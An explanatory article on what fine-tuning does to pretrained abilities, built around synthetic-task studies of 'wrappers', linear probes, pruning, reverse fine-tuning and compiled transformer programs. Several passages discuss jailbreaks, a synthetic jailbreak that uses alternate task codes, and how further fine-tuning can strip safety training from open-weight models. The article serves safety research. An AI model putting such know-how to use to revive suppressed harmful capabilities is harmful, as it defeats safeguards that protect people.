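# What fine-tuning does to pretrained capabilities: evidence from synthetic tasks

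## Why study fine-tuning in small models built for the purpose?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further, on a smaller and more specific set of examples, until its behaviour suits some purpose, such as reading X-ray images or declining to help with a weapon. Researchers can easily measure how the behaviour changes, but they know much less about what happens to the network's underlying abilities, especially those it no longer shows after fine-tuning.

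The first round of training is pretraining. A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and runs through billions or trillions of examples. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the text that actually came next more probable. The model develops abilities such as grammar and French because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in. The resulting "base model" has these abilities whether or not anyone wants them.

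Fine-tuning usually has several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose fine-tuning starts with supervised training on example answers, continues with preference tuning on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Safety fine-tuning, the part that trains a model to refuse harmful requests, uses the same methods with different examples.

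Every stage repeats one basic step. For each weight w, the algorithm works out how the error L would change if w grew slightly, and moves w the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The factor η is the learning rate. Most training software rescales the slope first, but η still controls how far the weights move per step. Fine-tuning tends to use a smaller η than pretraining. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes this in its definition of fine-tuning and studies only further training on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate often one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average.

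Real training runs are less uniform than that. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the learning rates for a run of the later training stages of OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights. The rate started at about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ in mid-training, a late phase of pretraining. It was 3 × 10⁻⁵ at the start of supervised fine-tuning, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for preference tuning and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore started at less than half the mid-training rate, and reinforcement learning ran at about a 150th of it. *WildTrace* (2026) reports a similar gap for the larger Olmo 3 7B, with 8 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and 10⁻⁶ for the two stages after it. These differences may matter, because in small models the size of η affects how deep the changes go.

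### The parts of a transformer

Most leading language models are transformers. A transformer first turns every token of the input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks that share a layout but have different weights. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one block as two additions:

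h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors at all positions as they arrive from the block before. Attn is the attention layer. For each position it computes how relevant the other positions are, and brings in a weighted mix of information from them. In a model that counts how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, attention could do the gathering of the *a*'s. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron. The MLP layer handles each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the counting model it could turn what attention gathered into a number. (Some papers count the two matrices as two MLP layers.)

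The running total h is the residual stream. Each block's attention and MLP layers add to h without replacing it, so the last block outputs the original vectors plus the contributions of all these layers. Fine-tuning could therefore reverse the model's answer by changing one late layer, while the earlier blocks compute exactly what they did before. Whether fine-tuning actually works this way has to be measured.

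### Deleted, transformed or passed over

Suppose a model could do something after pretraining and, once fine-tuned, no longer does it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues set out three hypotheses about what has happened inside:

- **Minimal transformation.** The old ability is still there, and fine-tuning has added a small change on top of it, for instance a negation.
- **Deletion.** The old ability is gone.
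- **Amplification of another ability.** Fine-tuning has strengthened the use of some other ability that also suits the input, and the old one goes unused.

A fine-tuned model can be compared to a hotel receptionist who speaks French and English and whose manager tells her to stop using French with guests. A year later, a guest asks her something in French and gets no French reply. She may have lost the language. She may understand the question and have an answer ready in French, but replace it at the last moment with a stock apology. Or she may just answer in English, as she always could, without using her French. The guest cannot tell which it is. Sending her to work in Lyon would show whether she had lost her French, because she would then need about as long to learn it as a colleague who never spoke any, instead of the few days it should otherwise take.

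Early hints came from jailbreaks, specially crafted prompts that can often get harmful answers out of safety-tuned models. Jain, Kirk and colleagues say this arguably supports the idea that fine-tuning promotes some abilities and inhibits others. A successful jailbreak is strong evidence that fine-tuning did not delete the ability in question, but it doesn't show which of the other two hypotheses is right. A failed jailbreak rules out none of the three, since a better prompt might have worked.

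The hypotheses can also both be true. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on strings that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps before decaying too. This suggests that fine-tuning can suppress a capability early on and delete it much later.

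### What large language models leave open

Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run on very different computations. Researchers therefore have to look inside the model. With a large model, they don't know which abilities it had before fine-tuning or which data taught it those abilities, and they need both facts to interpret what they find. Jain, Kirk and colleagues give this as their reason for working mainly with artificial tasks.

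The data half of the problem is partly due to secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed as limited, and cites research that finds inconsistent transparency about training data. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 remove that obstacle, but their training corpora are huge and come with no inventory of the abilities a model will learn from them. For example, before anyone can say that fine-tuning deleted a model's ability to write a story with a twist, they need to know that the base model had that ability, roughly how well it could do it, and whether stray examples in the fine-tuning data preserved it.

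Fast relearning is evidence that an ability survived fine-tuning only if a model that never had the ability learns it more slowly. Testing this with a large language model requires pretraining a second model without the relevant text, which is expensive, and making sure that none of that text was included.

### What an artificial task buys, and what it costs

The experimenter knows what went into a model built for a synthetic task because they chose it. There are two main ways to set this up. One is to write the ability into the model without any training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that does this by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. The other is to train a small model from scratch on strings generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rewriting rules with a probability attached to each. The strings come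 with coded instructions, such as one to count the *a*'s among the last 40 letters. This model learns its abilities from data, as ordinary pretrained models do, but the experimenter can list every task in that data and knows how common each one was.

Control over the overlap between the old task and the new one matters even more for the three hypotheses. Suppose a model that counts *a*'s is fine-tuned to count *b*'s. If every fine-tuning string contains exactly one more *b* than *a*, the model can score perfectly by counting *a*'s and adding one. Without that regularity, it has to count the *b*'s. The experimenter can also set how familiar the new task is before fine-tuning, which no one can do with a commercial language model. Jain, Kirk and colleagues varied how often *b* was the letter to be counted in pretraining, from one in a thousand to three in ten.

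Small models are also easier to pretrain repeatedly. The network that Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained on grammar strings has six blocks and close to 3 million weights, so they could repeat its pretraining with five mixes of letters and for four lengths of time. At that scale, it also takes little compute to train a comparison model with no exposure to a given ability.

The simplicity that makes these small models easy to study also limits what they can show about large ones. Counting letters has one right answer, unlike telling a story or giving legal advice. The experimenters also chose a handful of separate tasks and marked each with its own code in the input, which made the abilities easy to tell apart. A large model has a great many abilities, and they may share parts. Barez and colleagues describe how single neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person.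 In a large model, it could therefore be harder to switch off one ability without damaging others, or to tell where one ends. Jain, Kirk and colleagues concede that their notion of a capability is idealised and that they do not expect every ability of a pretrained model to fit it. They describe the aim of work on synthetic tasks as developing concrete hypotheses, not necessarily explaining why large language models succeed. That seems the right way to take the results. A finding in a letter-counting model shows that fine-tuning can act in a certain way and gives researchers a test to try elsewhere, but it does not show that the same thing happens in a model thousands of times larger.

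### The two central papers

Much of the evidence comes from two papers. Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and five co-authors released the first in November 2023 and published it at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. They asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities or only adjusts the ones it already has. They tested this on compiled models and models trained on a grammar, with a further check on small language models that write children's stories. The paper introduced the term "wrapper" for a small learned change on top of a surviving ability.

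The second paper is *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by Jain, Lubana and colleagues, most of them at the company Five AI or the University of Oxford. It appeared in July 2024 and then at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2024. It has a narrower subject than the first paper, namely what mechanism a model acquires in safety fine-tuning and how jailbreaks and other attacks get past it. The team built artificial instructions that combine an operation with a thing to perform it on, because neither alone decides whether a request is harmful. For example, "design" is harmless with "a cycle" but harmful with "a bomb". They compared three ways of training a model to refuse and repeated some of the measurements on Llama, Meta's family of open language models. Their conference slides present the controlled setting as a way to generate plausible hypotheses, much as the first paper does.

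Jain and Lubana co-wrote both papers, and the second uses methods from the first. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Why the answer matters for safety

If safety fine-tuning deleted a model's ability to give dangerous help, anyone who wanted it back would have to teach the model again, with suitable data and computing time, whereas a clever prompt or a little further training might restore an ability that was only suppressed. Jain, Kirk and colleagues warn that people who adapt a safe model to an unrelated task could unintentionally remove its safety training. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the most exposed. Their developers cannot recall them after release, and their safeguards are easier to remove, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

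The same distinction matters for useful abilities, because a model that seems to have lost one during fine-tuning may need only brief further training to recover it.

In practice, the difference between a suppressed capability and a deleted one is how much retraining it takes to bring it back, and researchers have begun to measure this. *DETER* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning on medical text from PubMed a model needs before it predicts such text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. Medicine stands in for knowledge that a developer might want to keep out. Some of the models were pretrained on data with medical documents filtered out. Others underwent a procedure that suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining, rather than by fine-tuning a finished model. The second group needed substantially more retraining than the first, so an ability that a model never learned is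 not necessarily the hardest to teach it.

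## What is a wrapper, and how can one be detected?

To tell a suppressed ability from a deleted one, researchers need a definition of "ability" that does not depend on what the model outputs. Jain and colleagues give one in their 2023 paper. They split every input x into two parts: an identifier x_i, which marks the task, and the data x_d, on which the model performs it. In the letter-counting model, x_i is the code for "count the *a*'s" and x_d is the string of letters. A capability C comes with a function f_C that maps data to correct answers, here a string to its number of *a*'s. A model M with L layers possesses C if, for every input x that carries C's identifier, there is some layer l ≤ L such that

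Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

Jain and colleagues define Read_l, a linear readout, as a single linear layer trained on pretraining data to turn the model's intermediate output at layer l into an answer.

Since l can be any layer, a model can have a capability that never shows in its output. If a network's third block computes the number of *a*'s, the network can count *a*'s under this definition, even if it outputs something else after its sixth block. The definition also ties each capability to a stated set of inputs. Jain and colleagues compare this to an 8-bit adder, which can add only numbers that fit into 8 bits. Given larger numbers, it overflows and returns a well-formed but wrong answer.

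The restriction to linear readouts matters because a powerful enough readout could compute the answer itself from whatever trace of the letters remained, and almost any model would then possess almost any capability. A linear readout can do much less, but counting is an easy case for it. If an attention layer just averages the vectors of the last 40 letters, the average reflects the share of each letter, and a linear readout can convert that share into a count. A model could therefore meet the definition for a letter that it never had to count, which is a good reason to compare any readout with one from a model that never learned the task.

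### Relevance, and what counts as a wrapper

The second definition describes how an old capability C relates to a new task. Suppose fine-tuning can add a function g that acts on the old result, so that the model computes g(f_C(x_d)), or g∘f_C for short, and this is correct on all the data that the fine-tuning set is drawn from. C is strongly relevant to the task if g∘f_C is also correct on every input the task covers, and weakly relevant if it is correct only on that data.

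In the earlier counting example, the fine-tuning strings always contain exactly one more *b* than *a*, so g(n) = n + 1 converts the model's count of *a*'s into the correct count of *b*'s. For a string with seven *a*'s and eight *b*'s, this correctly gives 8. It also gives 8 for a new string with seven *a*'s and three *b*'s, which is wrong. No other g would work for all strings, because the number of *a*'s does not determine the number of *b*'s. Counting *a*'s is therefore weakly relevant. If the model could already count *b*'s, that capability would be strongly relevant, and g could return the count unchanged.

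Jain and colleagues also give a natural-language example, in which a model must continue a film review with the same sentiment. Spotting negative words is a weakly relevant capability, because such words usually appear in bad reviews, but it fails on "definitely not bad". Recognising the sentiment of the whole passage is a strongly relevant one.

The paper's formal sections use "wrapper" only for the weakly relevant case. There, Jain and colleagues could often find particular neurons or layers in the second half of the network that seemed to carry out g. In such cases, they call g a wrapper and the combination a wrapped capability. If the old behaviour comes back once they remove the wrapper or train the model to forget it, they say the capability has been revived.

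The paper's abstract and introduction use "wrapper" more loosely, for any minimal transformation on top of a relevant capability, and the abstract refers to a model's "safety wrapper". This wider sense is more useful for discussing language models, but it makes it easy to claim more than the evidence supports. The clearest wrappers appeared where the fine-tuning data offered a shortcut through the old capability. Learning to refuse harmful requests may offer no such shortcut, so whether it also produces a wrapper has to be tested separately.

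### What each hypothesis predicts

Jain and colleagues use four tests: attention maps, linear probes, pruning and reverse fine-tuning. The table shows roughly what to expect from each test when a model that counted *a*'s learns to count *b*'s, depending on whether fine-tuning wrapped the old capability, deleted it, or strengthened another the model already had.

| Test | Wrapped | Deleted | Different ability strengthened |
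|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Attention stays on the *a*'s | Attention leaves the *a*'s | Attention shifts to the *b*'s |
| Linear probe for the number of *a*'s | About as accurate as before fine-tuning | No better than on a model that never counted *a*'s | Could go either way |
| Pruning a few neurons | Old task returns, new task suffers | Old task does not return | Old task may return, if a few neurons control the choice |
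| Reverse fine-tuning | Old task returns fast | As slow as in a model that never learned it | Old task returns fast |

No single row reliably separates all three possibilities. For example, fast relearning is expected both for a wrapped capability and for an intact one that the model has stopped using.

### Attention maps

An attention map is a grid of a model's attention weights, which set how much each token in a string draws from the others. The attending tokens run along one side and the attended tokens along the other. In a model compiled to count *a*'s, the map shows high weights at the *a*'s. A researcher then fine-tunes the model to count *b*'s and plots the map again for the same string. If the weights at the *a*'s are still high, the model is still retrieving information from them.

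This test requires no further training and no labels. It works best on compiled models, whose attention maps are readable because each model implements a program that a person wrote, and Jain and colleagues use it mainly on those models.

Attention maps are limited evidence because an attention weight gives only the strength of the connection between two positions. The model uses other weights to compute a separate vector from the attended token, and this vector carries the information between the positions. If fine-tuning set that vector to zero for every *a*, the map would look the same, but the count would be lost. Jain and colleagues themselves write that heavy attention to a token implies influence only "in a crude sense".

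### Linear probes

A probe is a practical version of the readout in the definition of a capability. For the grammar models, Jain and colleagues froze the fine-tuned network, fed it strings from the grammar, and recorded the residual stream at the answer's position after each of the six blocks. They trained a separate linear layer on each of the six recordings for 4,000 steps to predict the correct answer to the old task. They then plotted the probes' accuracy at each block alongside the same curve for the model before fine-tuning. Where the two curves match, the number of *a*'s is still available at the same depth.

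A probe can find a property in a model's internal vectors even if the model doesn't use that property to make predictions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that researchers train the model and the probe separately, so a good probe score shows only that the vectors correlate with the property. Belinkov cites an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy, in which they trained models on data where a linguistic property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

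A more basic worry is that the probe may have learned the task itself, since it trains on correct answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced the standard check. One trains a second probe of the same kind on random labels, which the model cannot have encoded, and subtracts:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

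A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones is mostly memorising. If it scored only 20% on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones would probably come from information in the model's vectors. Hewitt and Liang found that the gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was larger for linear probes than for small neural networks with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech. This supports using a linear probe.

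Random labels are harder to apply to letter counts, because the number of *a*'s is a property of the whole string. Belinkov notes that the method suits properties of single words, such as whether a word is a noun, and that it is less clear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows one solution for small synthetic tasks, which is to shuffle complete sequences of labels between strings. On parity, where the model tracks whether a running count is odd or even, control probes trained this way stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing, and the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

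Shuffling all the labels can still fail to rule out a simple cue. If the right answer depends on position in the text, a probe might do well just by detecting position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For letter counts, the comparable cue would be that some totals are much more common than others.

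Even the random-label check assumes, not quite correctly, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the same control task on a model with random weights. The score dropped substantially, so it had depended on the model's vectors as well as on the probe. Belinkov describes a different baseline, training the probe on a randomly initialised network. Such probes can recover a surprising amount, as the averaging example above would suggest.

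A probe's training data can also mislead researchers. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes that detect harmful requests from a language model's internal vectors. One of them, on Google's Gemma 3 4B, scored 98.8% on data like its training data but 7.5% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Apparently it had picked up surface patterns. The regularity planted in the counting task can cause the same problem. If every string has one more *b* than *a*, a probe can appear to read the number of *a*'s when it is really reading the number of *b*'s and subtracting one. Jain and colleagues avoid this in their main probing results by training the probe on strings drawn at random from the grammar and testing it on strings without the regularity.

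A low score is also ambiguous because the information may still be present in a form that no linear layer can extract. By the strict definition, the model has then lost the capability, though a little training might restore it.

### Pruning

Pruning tests for a wrapper by trying to remove it. Researchers set a few of the fine-tuned model's weights to zero and check whether the model goes back to counting *a*'s. Testing every weight separately would take one run per weight, so Jain and colleagues use calculus to estimate the effect of zeroing each one.

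Let L_old be the model's error on the old task, let w be the current value of some weight, and let g be the slope ∂L_old/∂w at that value (this g has nothing to do with the function g above). For small changes, the error moves along a straight line with that slope. Setting the weight to zero changes it by 0 − w, so

L_old(0) ≈ L_old(w) + (0 − w) · g = L_old(w) − w · g

The product w · g therefore estimates how much the old task's error would fall if the weight were set to zero. With a weight of 2 and a slope of 0.3, the error would fall by about 0.6. It would rise by the same amount if the slope were −0.3. For a whole neuron, which Jain and colleagues define as a row of a weight matrix, the estimate is the sum of the products for all the weights in the row.

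Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, developed a version of this score to make image networks smaller. To preserve the network's behaviour, they ignored the sign and removed the parts whose product was closest to zero. Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning*, give the signed form and note that removing parameters with a positive product lowers the error. Lubana and Dick later worked on the fine-tuning paper, which removes the parameters with the largest positive products.

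The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the fine-tuned model strings with the old task's code and measure its error against the old task's answers.
2. Compute the slope of that error for every weight.
3. Multiply each slope by its weight, adding up the products if the unit is a neuron.
4. Set the K weights or neurons with the highest scores to zero, all at once.
5. Measure accuracy on the old task and on the new one.

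If a wrapper sits in those K places, old accuracy should rise and new accuracy should fall.

The score is only an estimate, because error curves bend. If the slope changes at a rate h, the next term in the expansion adds ½ · h · w², which is 2h in the example above. With h = 0.1, the true improvement would be 0.4 instead of 0.6, and with h = 0.3 it would be zero. Molchanov and colleagues drop this term, partly because it takes a lot of computation. They also treat parameters as independent, although removing one changes the effect of removing another. To reduce the resulting error, they removed one unit at a time and then recalculated. Jain and colleagues remove all K neurons in a single step. This probably makes their choice of neurons worse than it could be, but it does not undermine a positive result, because they measure the accuracy directly in the last step.

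Zeroing weights has an advantage over resetting them to their values from before fine-tuning. Resetting enough of them rebuilds the old model, so the old behaviour must return whatever fine-tuning did. Zeroing copies nothing from the old model, so if the old behaviour returns, the remaining weights must be able to produce it.

After pruning, however, a network might be able to perform a task it never learned, because choosing which weights to delete can itself create an ability if there is enough freedom in the choice. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) took untrained networks with random weights and deleted a well-chosen set of them. Without any training of the remaining weights, accuracy on handwritten digits reached 80%, where chance is 10%. Deleting weights at random gave no improvement over chance. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) found that such subnetworks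 approach the accuracy of trained networks as the random network grows wider and deeper. *Slot Machines* (2021) reports that researchers found one inside a random ResNet-50, an image classifier, that matched a smaller trained network on the large photo collection ImageNet.

How much freedom pruning has depends on the number of choices. Choosing separately whether to keep each of 3 million weights takes 3 million yes-or-no decisions. In their clearest cases on grammar models, Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons. A network of that size has very roughly 10,000 neurons, and picking 10 of them is equivalent to about 110 yes-or-no decisions. It seems unlikely that so few decisions would be enough to build a letter counter out of unrelated parts. One could test this directly by applying the same pruning method to a network that had never learned to count *a*'s.

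Accuracy could also rise if the pruned model gave the most common answer to every string. To check this in the compiled models, Jain and colleagues removed a single weight and plotted the answers the model gave. It still gave many different answers.

A failed attempt at pruning is only weak evidence against a wrapper, because fine-tuning may have spread the wrapper over thousands of weights or put it into neurons that the old task also needs.

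### Reverse fine-tuning

The most direct test is to retrain the model on its old task. Researchers pretrain a model, fine-tune it on the new task, then fine-tune it again on data from the original pretraining task, recording how many training steps it takes for the old accuracy to return. Jain and colleagues argue that if this takes only a few steps, the first fine-tuning did not meaningfully alter the capability. They specify a lower learning rate for the second fine-tuning than for the first, because recovery through small updates is harder to attribute to learning from scratch.

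They add that one can formalise the argument with results from causality research on how quickly models adapt. These results support the argument less than the remark suggests.

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, consider two variables, one of which causes the other. Rain, for example, causes people to open umbrellas. One model stores how often it rains and how likely umbrellas are to be open given the weather. Another stores how often umbrellas are open and how likely rain is given whether they are open. Both can fit the same observations perfectly. If it starts to rain more often, the first model has to update only the frequency of rain, because people still respond to rain as they did before. The second has to update both of its parts.

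If A and B each take N values, the first model must re-estimate N − 1 numbers and the second N² − 1. For N = 10, that is 9 numbers versus 99. Bengio and colleagues prove that the average gradient is zero for any part that the model had learned correctly and that the change did not affect, so training does not systematically move it. In 10,000 simulated runs, the model with the right causal direction adapted faster, and the difference was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples.

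If fine-tuning leaves f_C intact and adds only a small wrapper, the model should relearn quickly because little has to change, whereas a model that has lost f_C must rebuild it. This is plausible, but the result shows only that an intact mechanism leads to fast adaptation. Using reverse fine-tuning to detect a wrapper requires the converse, that fast adaptation implies an intact mechanism. The proof also assumes that separate mechanisms have separate parameters, which is not guaranteed in a transformer.

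Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, call the parameter-counting argument appealing but not rigorous, because the standard guarantees for this kind of training typically do not depend on the number of parameters to update. The guarantee they use instead is

expected remaining error after T steps ≤ (‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / c + c · B²) / (2√T)

Here θ₀ is the model's starting weights, θ* is the nearest set of weights that solves the new problem, c sets the step size and B limits how steep the error can be. The comparison between two models depends on each one's distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖. When the change affects the cause, as with the rain, the correct model's squared distance is smaller by a factor of at least the number of values. When the change affects the effect, the model with the wrong causal direction can start closer and adapt faster, as it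 did in one simulated setting. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) later found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other models with a built-in structure.

The guarantee in Le Priol and colleagues covers simple models whose error curve has a single valley, which excludes transformers. If a similar result holds for transformers, fast relearning shows only that the fine-tuned weights are close to *some* weights that perform the old task, not that the old mechanism is still running.

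Fine-tuned weights may also stay close to the pretrained ones because of how researchers fine-tune. The grammar models were trained for 10,000 steps with AdamW, which moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At the smallest rate, 10⁻⁶, no weight could move by much more than about 0.01 in the whole run, so only small changes were needed to return to the original weights. Reverse fine-tuning is therefore better for measuring how much training it takes to restore a behaviour than for establishing what fine-tuning changed inside the model.

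### Which comparison rules out shared features?

Fast relearning has another possible cause. As Bengio and colleagues explain in their introduction, a learner can pick up a new concept very quickly if it already has most of the related ones. A fine-tuned model that had lost all ability to count *a*'s would still be able to recognise letters, restrict its count to the last 40 positions and turn a quantity into a number. These features could let it relearn the task quickly even though the original capability was gone. The comparison model therefore needs to have the same features but lack the ability to count *a*'s.

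Training a model from scratch on the old task is the weakest comparison, because nearly any pretrained network should learn the task faster.

Jain and colleagues therefore add a baseline that starts from a related task. They train a network to count *b*'s and then fine-tune it to count *a*'s, so it starts with a general ability to count. If a reverse fine-tuned model still learns faster, general counting skill cannot be the whole explanation. The margin was not always large. In the hardest case, the reverse fine-tuned model needed about 3,000 steps to recover the old ability, and the baseline needed about 4,500 to learn it. The two models also differed in more than whether they had previously learned to count *a*'s. The reverse fine-tuned model had been pretrained on five kinds of task, including finding the sixth occurrence of a letter. As Jain and colleagues describe the baseline, it had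 learned only to count *b*'s, so it may have had less practice with the letter *a*.

A never-learned control, which gets the same pretraining as the other model minus the examples of one ability, removes most of this difference. Jain and colleagues built one for their small story-writing models by leaving out every story labelled as having a twist, then fine-tuned it on stories with twists. Its learning speed shows how far general storytelling skill gets a model. It also gives the probes a sensible lower limit, since a probe for twists on this model can use only what the model learned from storytelling in general. If imperfect labels let a few twists into its pretraining, the control would learn faster than it should, and the advantage of the fine-tuned models would look smaller than it is. Such errors would weaken the evidence that the ability survived, so a positive result despite them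 is more convincing.

Jain and colleagues say they combine several tools because each has known pitfalls, and that consistent results make their conclusions more robust. How much more robust depends on whether the tools can fail for the same reason. Probes, pruning and reverse fine-tuning all use the old task's correct answers, so each could create or select the capability it appears to detect. But they would do so in very different ways. A probe adds one linear layer and leaves the model unchanged, pruning can only delete parts of the model, and reverse fine-tuning can adjust every weight, but only slightly. An artefact that affected all three would therefore have to be unusual.

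Evidence that needs no answer key is especially valuable here. Attention maps provide some, at least for compiled models. Jain and colleagues also built a synthetic jailbreak, in which pretraining gives the model several codes for the same counting task and fine-tuning uses only one of them. In some of these models, entering one of the other codes made the fine-tuned network count *a*'s correctly again, without further training or pruning.

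## What does fine-tuning do to a program compiled into a transformer?

A compiled model is the easiest place to look for a wrapper, because its weights come from a written program and researchers know what each part does. After fine-tuning, they can check which steps of the program changed. Jain and colleagues did this for two programs, one that counts letters and one that finds the fifth-largest letter in a string. The learning rate had a large effect on whether the old steps survived in both programs, but the pattern differed.

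### From a program to a set of weights

The programs are in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed it so that every instruction corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A RASP program starts with two sequences: `tokens`, which holds the letters of the input, and `indices`, which holds their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on). It has four main kinds of instruction:

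- **Elementwise operations** handle each position separately, like an MLP layer. For the input "hello", `tokens == "l"` is true at the third and fourth positions and false elsewhere.
- **`select`** compares all pairs of positions under some rule and records which pairs satisfy it. The result is a grid of yeses and noes, much like an attention map.
- **`aggregate`** averages the values at the positions that `select` picked out, like an attention head. A position that selects the values 10 and 20 receives 15.
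- **`selector_width`** counts how many positions each position has selected. If every letter in "hello" selects all copies of itself, the widths are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

RASP also has the limits of a transformer. For example, a RASP program can't loop a different number of times for different inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

The compiler Tracr turns such a program into weights. According to *Tracr*, the compiler first graphs the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then builds an MLP layer or attention head for each operation, places each one after those it depends on, and fills in the weight matrices. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network, so each coordinate of a vector in the compiled model belongs to a known variable.

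Counting needs a trick, since an attention head can only average. Tracr puts a special start token at the front of every string and makes the head attend equally to this token and to the w selected positions. The start token's share of the attention is then

x = 1 / (1 + w)

and the next MLP layer recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. With three selected letters, the start token gets a quarter of the attention, and the MLP layer returns 4 − 1 = 3.

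### The counting program, line by line

In slightly simplified notation, the program that Jain and colleagues compiled to count *a*'s has five lines:

1. `is_a = (tokens == "a")` marks every *a* with 1 and every other letter with 0.
2. `pick = select(is_a, indices, ==)` makes each position select all the positions whose mark equals its own index. The position with index 1 selects every *a*. The position with index 0 selects every other letter, and the remaining positions select nothing.
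3. `count = selector_width(pick)` counts the selections at each position.
4. `self = select(indices, indices, ==)` makes each position select only itself.
5. `out = aggregate(self, count)` copies each position's count to the output.

For the string "bacaa", the marks are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and the counts are 2, 3, 0, 0, 0. The number of *a*'s, 3, appears at the second position.

The compiled model has three blocks, each with one attention head and a two-layer MLP, and no normalisation, the rescaling step found in most transformers. Under Tracr's rules, the first block should mark the *a*'s, the second should select and count them, and the third should copy the result. The attention maps fit this layout, since the second position attends to the *a*'s in the middle block of the unmodified model.

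### Teaching the model to count *b*'s

Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count *b*'s. In some or all of the training strings, the number of *b*'s exceeded the number of *a*'s by a constant q, so the model could use the shortcut described earlier by counting the *a*'s and adding q. With q = 2, a model that does this answers 5 for any string with three *a*'s, which is correct only if the string has five *b*'s.

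A programmer would change one character in line 1 to count *b*'s properly, or leave all five lines unchanged and add q at the end to take the shortcut. Both edits are small, but one may be easier for gradient descent to find than the other.

Compiled models are hard to train because most of their weights are zero, which tends to cause sudden spikes in the gradient, especially with optimisers such as AdamW that adapt the step size for each weight. To deal with this, Jain and colleagues added random noise to the weights, too little to reduce the model's accuracy, and used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. They trained for 10,000 steps with 96 strings per step, at peak learning rates from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴.

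The table shows accuracy at counting *b*'s, in per cent. Each cell gives the accuracy on test strings with the constant difference, then on test strings without it. The columns give the share of training strings that had the difference.

| Learning rate | 0% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| 10⁻² | 96.3 / 98.8 | 99.4 / 95.9 | 99.6 / 97.0 | 98.3 / 0.2 |
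| 10⁻³ | 1.2 / 27.2 | 90.9 / 2.3 | 98.3 / 0.7 | 94.3 / 2.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0 / 28.7 | 65.1 / 5.6 | 84.2 / 2.1 | 98.3 / 0.2 |

At 10⁻², what the model learned depended on the training data. When every training string had the constant difference, the model scored 98.3% on strings with it and 0.2% on strings without it, as expected if it had learned the shortcut of adding q to the number of *a*'s. When no training string had the difference, the model scored 98.8% on strings without it. Having the difference in 80% of the training strings was not enough to produce the shortcut, and accuracy on strings without it was still 97.0%. At 90%, that accuracy fell to 39.3%.

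At the two lower learning rates, the model hardly learned to count *b*'s. With no shortcut available, it was right on fewer than 30% of strings. When a shortcut worked on only half of the training strings, the model trained at 10⁻³ still adopted it. Small updates were apparently enough to adjust the old answer but not to build a new counter within 10,000 steps.

The model's accuracy at counting *a*'s also collapsed, to 0.0% in the run at 10⁻² without the shortcut. This isn't evidence that fine-tuning deleted the capability, because the program has no line that reads an instruction and the model can give only one answer per string. If it correctly reports the number of *b*'s, its answer is wrong for *a*'s whenever the two counts differ.

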